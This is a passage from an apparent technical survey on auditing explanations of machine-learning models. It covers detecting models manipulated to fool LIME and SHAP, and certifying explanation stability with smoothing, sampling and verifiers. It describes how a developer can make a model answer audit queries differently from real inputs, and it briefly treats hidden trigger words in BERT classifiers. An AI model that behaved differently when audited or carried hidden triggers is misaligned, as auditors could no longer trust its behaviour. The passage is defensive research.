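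No method that uses only the models' answers on real houses could do better, because the two house models give identical answers on all of them. Such a method must explain both models in the same way, so it cannot identify which column either one uses. A tool that also queries impossible houses can identify the column, but whoever built the model can control its answers on those houses. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a limit on the guarantees that any after-the-fact explanation method can offer, and duplicated information is one reason to expect such a limit.

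Realistic queries seem safer for most deployment decisions. Their typical error is to attribute influence to a forbidden column that the model ignores, because the column is correlated with something the model uses. An auditor can investigate a false alarm, but may never learn of a dependence that the tool failed to report.

### Catching a manipulated model

Other defences keep LIME and SHAP and look for signs of manipulation. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, start from representative records that the auditor has collected, together with the model's decision on each. For every query that LIME or SHAP makes, their method finds the nearest real records and computes

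score = d_other / (d_same + d_other)

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours that got the same decision as the query, and d_other is the distance to those that got a different one. A low score means that the model's answer is out of line with its decisions on similar real cases. The auditor then compares the scores of the tool's queries with those of real records held back for the purpose. A large gap suggests that the model treats the tool's queries differently.

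They tested this on three datasets: COMPAS (records and risk scores of criminal defendants in Florida), German Credit, and Communities and Crime. With SHAP, the gap was at most 0.00 for the three honest models and at least 0.12 for the five manipulated ones, so any threshold in between separated them perfectly. With LIME, the honest models reached 0.11 and the manipulated ones started at 0.12, so perfect detection required a threshold between those values, which an auditor would have had to guess in advance. LIME's queries are less realistic than SHAP's, and even an honest model can behave oddly on unrealistic inputs.

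A companion method discards the suspicious queries and draws new ones before computing the explanation. On COMPAS, LIME's agreement with the features the model used was 0.31 for the unmanipulated model, and 0.23 and 0.10 for two manipulated ones. The defence raised the scores for the manipulated models to 0.30 and 0.31. Both methods need only query access, and scoring individual queries worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data. Neither method comes with a proof, and both depend on the auditor's records being representative.

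Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping that the tools' weaknesses will offset each other. The attack they studied works better when the model recognises a tool's queries more reliably, and they measured this reliability with an F1 score from 0 to 1. On COMPAS, the combined tool's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until F1 reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. They did not test an attack designed for the combination, and they offer no proof. Multiplication is also an odd choice, because a zero from either tool makes the product zero, so a manipulator who fully hides a feature from one tool hides it from the combined tool. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive one.

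A newer method, AXE, checks an explanation after a tool has produced it. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) reason that the features an explanation ranks highest should be enough to predict the model's output. For each record, AXE finds the real records that are most similar on those features alone and checks whether the model's decisions on those records predict its decision on the original one. It never queries the model on artificial inputs. In ten manipulated settings on the same three datasets, explanations that named the feature the model actually used scored at least 0.95, and explanations that named a decoy scored at most 0.77. Two older measures, which alter features and observe the output, scored a decoy above the real feature or failed to separate the two in half of their tests.

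These were easy cases, because each model relied on one feature and Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming a single feature. AXE has no proof behind it either. It measures how well a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it, so both floor-area columns would score equally well for both house models.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does provide a narrower proof, which shows cryptographically that the developer ran LIME correctly on a model fixed in advance, without revealing the model's weights. This prevents a developer from inventing an explanation or computing it on a different model. Yadav and colleagues point out that it cannot stop a developer from training the model itself to produce innocuous explanations.

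An auditor's ability to detect problems depends heavily on access. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors who see only individual decisions and their explanations. To check an explanation of one case, such an auditor needs other cases that the explanation also covers, but when there are many features, the region it covers is usually too small to contain any. They conclude that such auditing is impossible in typical high-dimensional settings.

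According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), an auditor who can only query a model cannot detect that someone has edited its parameters, but an auditor with both the training data and the code can. Even with those, an auditor cannot detect a developer who trains many models honestly and submits the one with the most convenient explanation. In the house example, gradient descent from different random starting weights divides the credit differently between the two columns, so a developer could keep retraining until they got the split they wanted. An auditor who reran the submitted code on the same data would get the same model and find nothing wrong.

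## Certifying that a prediction survives when more features are revealed

Xue and colleagues call an explanation consistent if the model, seeing only the highlighted features, predicts the same class as it does from the whole input. SHAP's explanation of the goldfish photograph passes this test. The model is 98.7% confident in "goldfish" with the whole photograph and 95.9% confident with only the top quarter of the patches. Revealing one more patch cuts its confidence in "goldfish" to 30.2% and raises its confidence in "axolotl" to 55.1%.

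Xue and colleagues show a similar failure on a chest X-ray. A pneumonia detector gives a probability of 25.5% for the whole image and 29.6% for the quarter of it that SHAP ranks highest. Adding one patch to that quarter raises the probability by about 20 points, to 50.1%, so revealing the remaining patches must lower it again. An auditor who compared only the first two numbers would miss these changes and conclude that the highlighted quarter accounts for the output.

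Full feature-addition stability would rule this out, but checking it means testing 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ masks when k of n features are highlighted. Xue and colleagues therefore certify two weaker properties. An explanation has incremental stability with radius r if revealing any set of up to r non-highlighted features leaves the prediction unchanged. It has decremental stability with radius r if removing any set of up to r non-highlighted features from the full input leaves the prediction unchanged. If both radii are at least half the number of non-highlighted features, the explanation is fully stable, because every mask is then within the certified radius of either the highlighted features alone or the full input. For an image with 64 patches, 16 of them highlighted, both radii must be at least 24.

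### Hiding features at random

An ordinary network offers no limit on how much one patch can change its output. Multiplicative smoothing (MuS), the method of Xue and colleagues, creates such a limit. Take any classifier h whose class scores lie between 0 and 1. Make many copies of the image, keep each patch with probability λ in each copy, black out the rest, run h on every copy, and average the scores. The result is a smoothed classifier f:

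f(x) = E[ h(x ⊙ s) ], where each sᵢ is 1 with probability λ and 0 otherwise

Suppose two masks differ in one patch and share the same random draws s. The resulting copies differ only when a draw keeps that patch, which happens with probability λ. A class score changes by at most 1 when the copies differ and not at all otherwise, so its average changes by at most λ. If the masks differ in r patches, the copies differ with probability at most rλ, so each average score changes by at most rλ. A function with this property is called λ-Lipschitz in the mask.

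The certified radius follows directly. Let gA be the smoothed score of the winning class when the model receives only the highlighted patches, and gB the score of the runner-up. Revealing r patches can lower gA by at most rλ and raise gB by at most rλ, so the winner stays ahead as long as 2rλ is less than the gap between them. The incremental radius is therefore

r = (gA − gB) / (2λ)

and the decremental radius is the same expression with the scores for the whole image.

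Suppose λ = 1/4 and the highlighted patches score 0.75 for "goldfish" and 0.15 for "axolotl". The gap is 0.6 and the radius is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the certificate covers one added patch. After one addition, "goldfish" still scores at least 0.5 and "axolotl" at most 0.4. After two, the scores could be 0.25 and 0.65, which would change the prediction to "axolotl".

The gap is at most 1, so the radius is at most 1/(2λ), which is one patch when λ = 1/2 and four when λ = 1/8. Certifying a radius of 24 would require λ to be 1/48 or less. At least two thirds of the copies of a 16-patch explanation would then be entirely black. This method therefore cannot certify full stability except in very small problems.

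The certificate has no sampling error, unlike the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues. If each of 64 patches were drawn independently, an exact average would need 2⁶⁴ masked copies, but the proof uses only each patch's probability of being kept, so the draws can depend on one another. Xue and colleagues in effect assign each patch a random position on a dial with q positions, then rotate a window that covers a fraction λ of the dial one position at a time. Each window position produces one copy, in which only the patches inside the window are visible. With q = 64 and λ = 1/4, 64 copies give the exact average, and each patch is visible in exactly 16 of them. An unlucky arrangement on the dial could make the smoothed model worse, though Xue and colleagues did not encounter one.

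### Why added noise does not work here

Cohen and colleagues add random noise to pixel values, and their certificate covers small changes to those values, but revealing a patch is a large change. A patch of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours has 2,352 values. If the patch is mid-grey, revealing it changes each value from 0 to 0.5, a distance of 0.5 × √2352, or about 24. That is several times the largest radius Cohen and colleagues could certify.

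Adding the noise to the mask instead would leak hidden features. Suppose a hidden pixel has value 0.8. Its mask entry is 0, and adding noise of 0.3 makes it 0.3, so the model receives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the auditor blacks out the pixel first and then runs the noisy model, the model receives 0. A proof about the first calculation does not apply to the second, which is the one that matters for the explanation. Multiplying by a random 0 or 1 avoids the problem because a hidden pixel stays at 0 either way. Xue and colleagues call this property masking equivalence and prove that additive noise can violate it. They also checked every possible one-patch addition on 250 ImageNet photographs and found that predictions survived more often with multiplicative smoothing than with noise added to the pixels.

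### What the smoothing certificates covered

Xue and colleagues tested MuS on two image models (Vision Transformer and ResNet50) using ImageNet photographs, and on the language model RoBERTa using tweets labelled by sentiment. They first fine-tuned each model on partly hidden inputs. The explanations were the top-ranked features from LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients or plain gradients.

DebugML, the research group's blog, reports a test of Vision Transformer on 2,000 photographs, with the top quarter of features ranked by SHAP as the explanation. With λ = 1/8, about 20% of the explanations were consistent and had a certified incremental radius of at least 1% of the image. One patch is 1.6% of the image, so some of these certificates may not cover even one patch.

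The gap is usually small because each copy shows so little of the image. When the explanation has 16 patches and λ is 1/8, each copy contains two visible patches on average, and few models can classify a photograph confidently from two patches. Copies of the whole image contain eight on average, which fits the finding that decremental radii were larger than incremental ones.

Xue and colleagues also attacked 250 explanations by searching for features to reveal that would change the prediction. The attack often failed even when it could reveal up to half of the image, and they concluded that the certificates are quite conservative. They are probably right, but the search may have missed features that would have changed the prediction.

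To compare how many features different explanation methods need, Xue and colleagues added features in ranked order until the explanation was consistent and both its radii were at least 1. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and plain gradients the most, but the differences were often small, and the researchers did not consider the comparison decisive.

As with the method of Cohen and colleagues, these certificates apply to the smoothed classifier f, not the original h. To rely on one, the hospital must deploy f, which runs h 64 times per X-ray on images with most of their patches missing. This can reduce accuracy, and the loss was largest for ResNet50. Xue and colleagues described the loss as small, at least for transformers, but two years later Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that small values of λ "significantly degrade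 accuracy".

Smoothing can also make a model miss small tumours, which for some medical uses is a more fundamental problem than lower average accuracy. The guarantee requires that no single patch can change a smoothed score by more than λ. With λ = 1/8, a small tumour that lies entirely within one patch can raise the score for "tumour" by at most 12.5 points, so if the rest of the X-ray looks clearly healthy, the smoothed model will call the patient healthy. This matters less for a disease such as COVID-19, which often affects large areas of the lungs.

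For small radii, an auditor can use a simpler method and try every addition on the original model. With 48 hidden patches, there are 48 ways to add one patch, 1,176 ways to add one or two, and 213,052 ways to add up to four. Four is the most that MuS can certify at λ = 1/8, and 213,052 runs is about twice what Cohen and colleagues used for a single certificate. An exhaustive check gives a worst-case guarantee for the deployed model with no loss of accuracy, but the check becomes impractical for thousands of images or finer patches. If the image has 196 patches and the explanation highlights 49, there are about 19 million ways to add up to four.

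### Measuring how often the prediction survives

Jin and colleagues call incremental stability "hard" stability, because a single bad addition is enough to violate it. Their alternative, soft stability, measures how often the prediction survives. For an explanation α, the stability rate at radius r is

τᵣ = Pr[ f(x ⊙ α′) ≅ f(x ⊙ α) ]

where α′ is a random mask, drawn with equal probability from all masks that add at most r features to α. Here f can be any classifier, smoothed or not. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability.

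The rate can differ between explanations that look alike. DebugML shows an image for which LIME and SHAP highlight largely the same patches. When up to two more patches are revealed, the prediction stays the same 37% of the time with LIME's selection and 76% with SHAP's.

The stability certification algorithm (SCA) estimates this rate in the most direct way possible. It draws N random additions, runs the model on each, and reports the share that leave the prediction unchanged. A standard result on averages, Hoeffding's inequality, says how many draws are enough. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

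N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = δ = 0.1, the required number of draws is 2.996/0.02, or 150 after rounding up. An estimate of 0.76 from 150 draws means the true rate is between 0.66 and 0.86, with 90% confidence. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number of draws to 14,979. This number does not depend on the size of the image or on r.

Jin and colleagues also offer a "hard" version for cases in which every draw leaves the prediction unchanged. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of all additions would flip the prediction. Each draw then misses them with probability less than 1 − ε, so N draws all miss them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is at most δ if

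N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = δ = 0.1, this is 2.303/0.105, which rounds up to 22 draws. Jin and colleagues used 150 draws for both versions in their experiments. If all 150 leave the prediction unchanged, the same formula gives 90% confidence that at most about 1.5% of additions change it.

The name of this second version is misleading because hard stability means that no addition of features flips the prediction, whereas 22 draws without a flip show only that probably at most one in ten additions would flip it. The smoothing certificate gives a worst-case guarantee, while SCA gives an average-case one.

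### Rare failures and deliberate ones

Suppose the hospital's classifier relies on heart-monitor wiring. The explanation highlights 49 lung patches out of 196, and the prediction flips whenever the one hidden patch containing the wiring is revealed, so the explanation fails hard stability at a radius of 1. But if the auditor runs SCA with r = 4, only 2.7% of the possible additions include that patch. A test with 22 draws would miss it 55% of the time, and a developer who could repeat the test in private would soon have a passing result to submit. With 150 draws, the chance of missing it falls to 1.6%.

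More draws do not help much if the failure depends on a combination of features. If the prediction flips only when two particular patches appear together, about one addition in 1,800 contains both, so 150 draws have a 92% chance of missing every such addition. Catching the pair with 99.9% probability takes about 12,500 draws, though someone who already knows the pair can show the flip with a single test.

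Uniform sampling also gives little weight to small additions. There are far more ways to add four patches than to add one, so with r = 4 and 147 hidden patches, 97% of the draws add exactly four, and only about one in 130,000 adds a single patch. An explanation could fail for every single-patch addition and still have a stability rate above 0.9999 at radius 4. Jin and colleagues mention a more cautious definition that would prevent this by computing a separate rate for each number of added patches and taking the lowest. An auditor should probably use it. Single patches don't require sampling, since 147 runs check every one, while SCA would use 150 to get an estimate.

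Even without an adversary, changes in practice are unlikely to be uniformly random. A cable, a text label or the edge of a cropped image covers neighbouring patches, while a uniform draw selects patches scattered across the image. An auditor could sample connected blocks instead. The formulas for N would still hold, but the guarantee would apply only to connected blocks.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation of their certificates, which they describe as "statistical rather than robustly adversarial" and possibly insufficient in some high-stakes settings. An audit that the developer wants to pass seems to be one of those settings. The developer can also exploit the fact that SCA, like LIME and SHAP, runs the deployed model on inputs that never occur in use. For example, X-rays with most patches blacked out are easy to recognise, so a developer could train the model to give steady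 answers on them without changing its behaviour on real patients.

SCA does have one large advantage for an auditor. It needs only the ability to run the model, and the result applies to the system that the hospital will actually use. It can also identify bad explanations with little computation. If the prediction flips in 60 of 150 draws, the explanation is clearly unstable, and the auditor can reject it without assuming anything about adversaries.

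### Comparing the two methods

Jin and colleagues tested SCA on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each cut into 196 patches, and on 10,653 tweets from six classification tasks, with each token (a word or part of a word) as one feature. The models were Vision Transformer, ResNet50, ResNet18 and RoBERTa. The explanations were the top quarter of features from LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and MFABA, a newer gradient-based method. A random selection of features served as a baseline.

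SCA still gave informative results after as many as 100 patches were added, while MuS cannot certify any radius beyond 1/(2λ). Jin and colleagues conclude that SCA provides stronger guarantees. This is true in one sense, because SCA reaches much larger radii. But SCA certifies a claim about most additions, which is easier to establish than the claim about all additions that MuS certifies. On RoBERTa, MuS was sometimes competitive at small radii, though only with λ = 1/8.

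SCA was more useful than MuS for choosing between explanation methods. On the image models, LIME and SHAP had higher SCA stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and every method did better than random selection. The MuS certificates hardly differed between methods. On RoBERTa, even the methods' SCA stability rates differed little.

### Mild smoothing

SCA doesn't require smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing often raises the stability rate. They call smoothing mild when λ is at least 0.5, so that each copy keeps at least half of the features on average. In tests on 200 photographs and 200 tweets, the two ResNets improved most among the image models, and RoBERTa improved more than Vision Transformer. The improvement was clearest at small radii. Accuracy fell much less than with λ = 1/4, and it fell more gradually for the transformers than for the ResNets, probably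 because the transformers' original training had included randomly hidden inputs. The stability tests used random selections of a quarter of the features as explanations, so they show that smoothing makes the models more stable in general, but not how much it would help explanations from SHAP or LIME.

Jin and colleagues explain the effect by writing the model's output as a sum of contributions from groups of features, where a group contributes only when all its members are visible. Random hiding leaves each feature visible with probability λ and a whole group of m features visible with probability λᵐ, so smoothing multiplies the group's contribution by λᵐ. With λ = 0.8, a single patch keeps 80% of its contribution, a pair keeps 64%, and a group of ten keeps 11%. Smoothing therefore mostly suppresses effects that depend on many patches appearing together, the kind that can make a prediction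 flip unexpectedly.

They turn this into a theorem about the stability rate. Let γ be the distance from the model's output to the decision boundary, and let Q measure the total contribution that added features could make. Then

τᵣ ≥ 1 − Q/γ for the original model, and τᵣ ≥ 1 − λQ/γ for the smoothed one

The formula for Q in the May 2025 version of the paper leaves out groups that mix highlighted and hidden features, but including them would not change the factor λ. A more serious limitation is that the theorem uses the same γ for both models, even though smoothing can also move the output closer to the boundary. For example, if a model's score is a sum of contributions from single patches and the boundary is at zero, smoothing multiplies both the score and its distance from the boundary by λ, so no prediction changes and the stability rate stays the same. The theorem makes an improvement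 plausible for models with strong interactions between patches, but the evidence that it happens in practice comes from the experiments.

Before crediting a system with this improvement, an auditor must again check which version is in use. Mild smoothing changes the model, so the hospital would have to average the model's predictions over dozens of partly hidden copies of every X-ray (Jin and colleagues used 32 in the stability tests and 64 when measuring accuracy). Mild smoothing also provides almost no worst-case protection, since MuS can certify at most one added patch at λ = 0.5 and none above 0.5.

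## Certifying that a saliency map does not move

A certificate of feature-addition stability takes the highlighted patches as given, so it offers no protection if someone alters the X-ray to make the tool highlight different patches. Ruling that out requires a proof of map stability, and Levine and colleagues were the first to give one that works on ImageNet photographs.

The certificate is a lower bound on the top-K overlap, the number of top K pixels that remain in the top K after an attack. It applies to maps averaged over noisy copies of the input, as in SmoothGrad, with every score scaled to between 0 and 1.

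### From a gap in scores to a guaranteed overlap

The proof extends the smoothing theorem for classifiers, treating a score of 0.9 like a 90% share of the vote. Let sᵢ be the average score of pixel i, σ the standard deviation of the noise and ρ the length of the largest change an attacker can make to the image. Such a change can move Φ⁻¹(sᵢ) by at most ρ/σ. In the worst case one pixel falls by that much while another rises by that much, so pixel i stays ahead of pixel j if

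Φ⁻¹(sᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(sⱼ) ≥ 2ρ/σ

With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2, the right side is 0.3. A pixel that scores 0.9 will then stay ahead of every pixel that scores 0.83 or less.

Guarantees about pairs of pixels give a guarantee about overlap once the pixels are ranked by average score. If the pixel ranked i stays ahead of the pixel ranked 2K − i, at least i of the top K pixels stay in the top K. For example, when K = 1,000 and i = 800, the condition is that the pixel ranked 800 stays ahead of the one ranked 1,200. If only 799 of the top 1,000 stayed there after an attack, 201 newcomers would join them. Only 200 pixels have ranks from 1,001 to 1,200, so at least one newcomer must have ranked below 1,200. But all of the first 800 pixels stay ahead of that newcomer, so they must be in the new top 1,000 too, which contradicts there being only 799.

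Sampling adds some error. With q noisy copies, n pixel values and confidence p, every estimate is within

c = √( ln(2n / (1 − p)) / (2q) )

of the true average. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. At 95% confidence, c is 0.395 with the 50 copies that SmoothGrad normally uses and 0.031 with 8,192 copies. The error can flatter the leading pixel and penalise its rival, so the gap between them must be at least 2c, which is why SmoothGrad with 50 copies needs a gap of 0.79.

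The distribution of SmoothGrad's scores probably explains why the guarantee stays weak even with 8,192 copies. Levine and colleagues scale each map so that its largest score is 1, and a few extreme values then push nearly all the others towards zero. With ρ and σ as above, a pixel with an average score of 0.10 is guaranteed to stay ahead only of pixels that score below about 0.006. In an experiment that supports this explanation, they set all scores in the top 1% to 1 so that the extreme values no longer compressed the rest, and the guarantees became useful.

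### Reducing the scores to 0 and 1

Before averaging the noisy copies' maps, Sparsified SmoothGrad replaces the highest scores in each map (the top tenth, for example) with 1 and the rest with 0. A pixel's average score is then the share of copies in which it ranked in the top tenth. Pixels that nearly always rank there score close to 1 and most others close to 0, which produces the wide gaps that the theorem requires. A pixel that scores 0.9 stays ahead of every pixel that scores 0.76 or less, even after allowing for sampling error with 8,192 copies.

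The method also limits how far a single pixel can fall in the ranking. A pixel in the top tenth of at least half the copies scores at least 0.5 in the averaged map. Only a tenth of the pixels in each copy get a 1, so at most a fifth can score 0.5 or higher, which puts the pixel in the top fifth. With an attack of size 0.03 and sampling error taken into account, the pixel is still certain to be in the top 31%.

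Levine and colleagues obtained useful overlap guarantees for ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet photographs, with K set to a fifth of the pixel values and ρ = 0.03 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. This very small attack could change one pixel value by about 8 grey levels (steps on the 0–255 scale), or every value by about a fiftieth of a grey level.

A saliency map with a weak certificate can still be hard to attack. Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients, resisted attacks on CIFAR-10 about as well as a slightly relaxed form of Sparsified SmoothGrad. Yet on ImageNet the best certificate for Quadratic SmoothGrad guaranteed the survival of only 0.023% of the top pixels.

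### Other bounds on the whole map

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) report much larger guarantees in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*. They replace each score with a value that depends only on its rank, average over 50 noisy copies, and use a tool from privacy research that measures how much a change in the data can alter a randomised output. If an attacker can change every pixel value by 0.03, or about 8 grey levels, they calculate that at least 51% of the top pixels survive. In their test 66% survived, although the attack targeted the plain gradient map, not the defended one. At 0.04, the guaranteed share is 27% and the share that survived the test is 63%.

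These guarantees are hard to accept as they stand. The lemma behind them gives the effect of changing a single pixel value, but the proof does not account for how the effects of changing 150,528 values add up. The claimed guarantee also far exceeds what ordinary smoothing achieves. Changing every value by 0.03 moves the image a distance of about 11.6. With equally weak noise (σ = 0.1), the procedure of Cohen and colleagues could not certify distances much beyond 0.38, even with 100,000 noisy copies.

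For SHAP and similar tools, Lin and colleagues bound the change in the scores themselves. Let L again be the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. If the image moves by δ and the tool fills in missing features in the ordinary way, each SHAP score changes by at most 2Lδ, and the full list of d scores moves a distance of at most 2√d × Lδ. The bound is half as large for RISE, which hides random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible. Finding a small enough L is difficult. The simplest method multiplies the sizes of the network's weight matrices, which makes the bound uselessly large, like the one Dombrowski and colleagues proved for gradient maps.

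Even when these bounds are good, they give the auditor only one number per image. The hospital's auditor might learn that 80% of the top pixels will stay in the top set, but the 20% that may change could include every top pixel in the lungs.

### A verdict for each pixel

Anani and colleagues certify pixels individually. They treat the saliency map as a segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel in an image to a class, with "important" and "unimportant" as the classes. For each noisy copy of the image, they run the explanation tool and mark the top K% of pixels as important. The final verdict on a pixel is

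- important, if more than a share τ of the copies mark it as important
- unimportant, if more than a share τ mark it as unimportant
- abstain, otherwise

Each pixel with a verdict has the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

This is the radius for classifiers with pA = τ and pB = 1 − τ. With the default settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.674 and R is about 0.10. The auditor chooses σ and τ in advance, so the radius is the same for every certified pixel in every image, and only the number of certified pixels varies.

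Anani and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. For a single pixel, at least 89 of the 100 copies must agree to be confident that the true share exceeds 75%. If the 0.1% has to cover all 50,176 pixels of an image, a simple correction for multiple tests raises the minimum to 96. A stricter τ needs more copies. When they raised τ to 0.95, certification rates fell to zero, because 100 copies are too few even if they all agree. If the true share were exactly 95%, all 100 would still agree 0.6% of the time, which is more than the permitted error.

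The proof shows that a certified pixel cannot switch from important to unimportant, or the reverse, within the radius. Their theorem is stated slightly too strongly, as a guarantee that the pixel keeps its verdict throughout the radius. Near the edge, a pixel's share of the vote can drop from just over 75% to just over 50%, in which case the procedure would abstain on the altered image.

This method has a practical advantage over smoothing a classifier, because it changes only the explanation and the hospital can keep its original model. It also works with any explanation tool. But the certified map describes how the model behaves on X-rays with a lot of added noise, about 38 grey levels per value if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The certificate also does not cover the prediction, so an attacker might change the diagnosis with an alteration inside the radius, and the map would still highlight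 the same pixels.

An auditor can also misread an abstention. Suppose the map certifies part of the lungs as important and abstains on the heart-monitor wiring. The wiring might still have been in the top tenth of pixels in 70% of the copies, so the auditor has not ruled out that the model relies on it.

### How small the certified changes are

A radius of 0.10 covers a change of about 26 grey levels to a single pixel value. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the radius covers about 0.07 of a grey level per value. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed their attacks to change each value by up to 8 grey levels, more than a hundred times as much. The table compares the radius with several changes to an image of this size.

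| Change to the image | Distance | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.10 | 1 |
| Rounding every value to a whole grey level | 0.44 | 4 |
| Changing every value by 1 grey level | 1.5 | 15 |
| Changing every value by 8 grey levels | 12.2 | 120 |

All these figures depend on pixel values running from 0 to 1, but Anani and colleagues do not state their scale. If they added the noise after the usual ImageNet normalisation, which divides pixel values by about 0.23, the certificate covers a change of only about 0.015 of a grey level per value.

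The rounding example matters in practice because scanners often record X-rays with more than 256 grey levels, and converting them to the standard 256 involves rounding. The certificate does not cover that conversion. The map would almost certainly remain stable anyway, since the rounding is tiny compared with the noise in the vote and isn't chosen to alter the map. The guarantee covers only very small changes because it has to hold for the most damaging change of a given size.

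More noise gives a larger radius, but fewer pixels qualify. Anani and colleagues tested radii up to 0.22, and the share of certified pixels fell for most methods as the radius grew.

### Which methods earned certificates

They compared 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet models: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Sampling takes a lot of computation, so they tested only 100 photographs, all of which ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified correctly with high confidence. Harder images might give worse results. They ran each method at the input layer, where it scores individual pixels, and at the final layer, where it scores the cells of a coarse grid that they enlarged to the size of the image.

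At the input layer, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels and LRP came second. Integrated gradients and most other gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels. Nearly all methods did better at the final layer, including Grad-CAM and its relatives. But on ViT-B/16, the Grad-CAM family did poorly even at that layer, while RISE still did well. Anani and colleagues did not test LRP on this transformer because it is difficult to adapt.

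RISE also takes far more compute than LRP, the other leading method. It uses 6,000 random masks for each map, so 100 noisy copies of one image require 600,000 runs of the model, six times as many as Cohen and colleagues used to certify one prediction. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass per copy.

The share of certified pixels can be misleading because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. With K = 10, a method could certify 90% of an image without certifying any pixel as important. Anani and colleagues therefore also measured localisation, the share of pixels certified as important that fell in the correct picture of a four-picture composite. RISE, LRP and Occlusion (which slides a blank square across the image) scored close to perfect at the input layer with K = 10.

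Localisation scores have the opposite weakness, since a method can score well by abstaining on almost every pixel. At the input layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients had the best localisation score at the default radius but certified almost no pixels.

The clearest warning comes from plain gradients and guided backpropagation, whose final-layer maps are nearly constant and locate the right picture no better than chance. Max-pooling causes the grid patterns in these maps, and the two methods had the highest certification rates on all four convolutional networks. On ResNet-18 they even passed a deletion test. The model's confidence dropped sharply when Anani and colleagues removed the pixels certified as important, probably because deleting a regular grid of pixels damages the whole image. An auditor who relied on certification rates and deletion tests would have approved both methods, since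 only the composites revealed the problem.

Certified classifiers have a similar problem. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is stable under any change to the image.

### Certificates for text

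Certificates for images rely on changes too faint to notice. Words can't be changed that slightly, so researchers usually consider synonyms instead. *S-GBT* (2026) certifies that a text classifier's label stays the same when any combination of words is replaced by close synonyms. In a sentence of 20 words with eight synonyms each, that covers about 10¹⁹ variants. The certificate covers only the label, so the explanation may still change. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) examines explanations, using models with up to 70 billion parameters, but it measures stability without proving it. Its main score is the share of texts whose most important word changes after a perturbation.

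Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, consider an attacker who changes a few words of a text to alter the prediction and wants the explanation to keep pointing to other words. They prove that at least some of the altered words will appear among those the explanation ranks as most important, which is a different guarantee from map stability.

The method applies to classifiers that vote. Each vote comes from a copy of the text that shows only a few randomly chosen words, and a word's importance depends on how often the copies that include it vote for the winning label. Suppose a film review has 20 words, each copy shows four of them, and "negative" leads "positive" by 55% to 45%. An attacker who changes one word can influence only the fifth of the copies that show it. To change the result, the attacker must switch at least 5% of all votes to "positive", which raises the "positive" share among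 those copies by at least 25 percentage points. Any other word appears, on average, in only about one in six of the switched copies, so the "positive" share among the copies that show it rises by about 4 points. The attack therefore draws attention to the altered word.

An altered word may still miss the top of the list if it started with a very low score, so the theorem uses the original scores to determine how many altered words must appear in a list of a given length. Wang and Jia tested this with BERT, an older language model, on film reviews and news articles. The guaranteed share of altered words rose when the list was longer and fell when the attacker could change more words.

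Wang and Jia also attacked the classifiers with hidden trigger words. On long film reviews, the five top-ranked words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Shapley values, because they were computed for the underlying model instead of the voting classifier, which would have required too much computation.

If the audited system already uses this kind of voting, the importance scores require almost no extra computation, because they reuse the same votes. Otherwise, the developer would have to deploy a classifier that runs the model about 1,000 times per text with 80% of the words hidden.

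The guarantee an auditor needs depends on the threat model. If an attacker tries to change the explanation without changing the prediction, the explanation should stay the same. But if the attacker changes the prediction, an unchanged explanation would hide the attack.

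## Proving explanations with neural network verifiers

A neural network verifier works on the network's own weights, whereas randomized smoothing certifies a voting procedure built around a network or an explanation tool. The verifier's proofs therefore apply to the model that the hospital deploys, with no added noise or sampling error. The user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output. The verifier tries to prove that no input in the region produces that output, or to find one that does. For an X-ray classifier, the region could be every image within two grey levels per pixel of a given X-ray, and the forbidden output could be any change of diagnosis.

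Testing individual inputs cannot cover such a region, so a verifier computes bounds that hold for all of it at once. For example, the two-pixel model x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs the larger of its two pixel values. Suppose both pixels lie between 0.9 and 1, and outputs above 1.02 are forbidden. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.1, and the sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This upper bound is too loose to rule out a forbidden output, because it adds the highest x₂ to the highest ReLU output, and the two cannot occur together.

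Better methods keep track of how each quantity depends on the input. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, they bound the ReLU with a straight line:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

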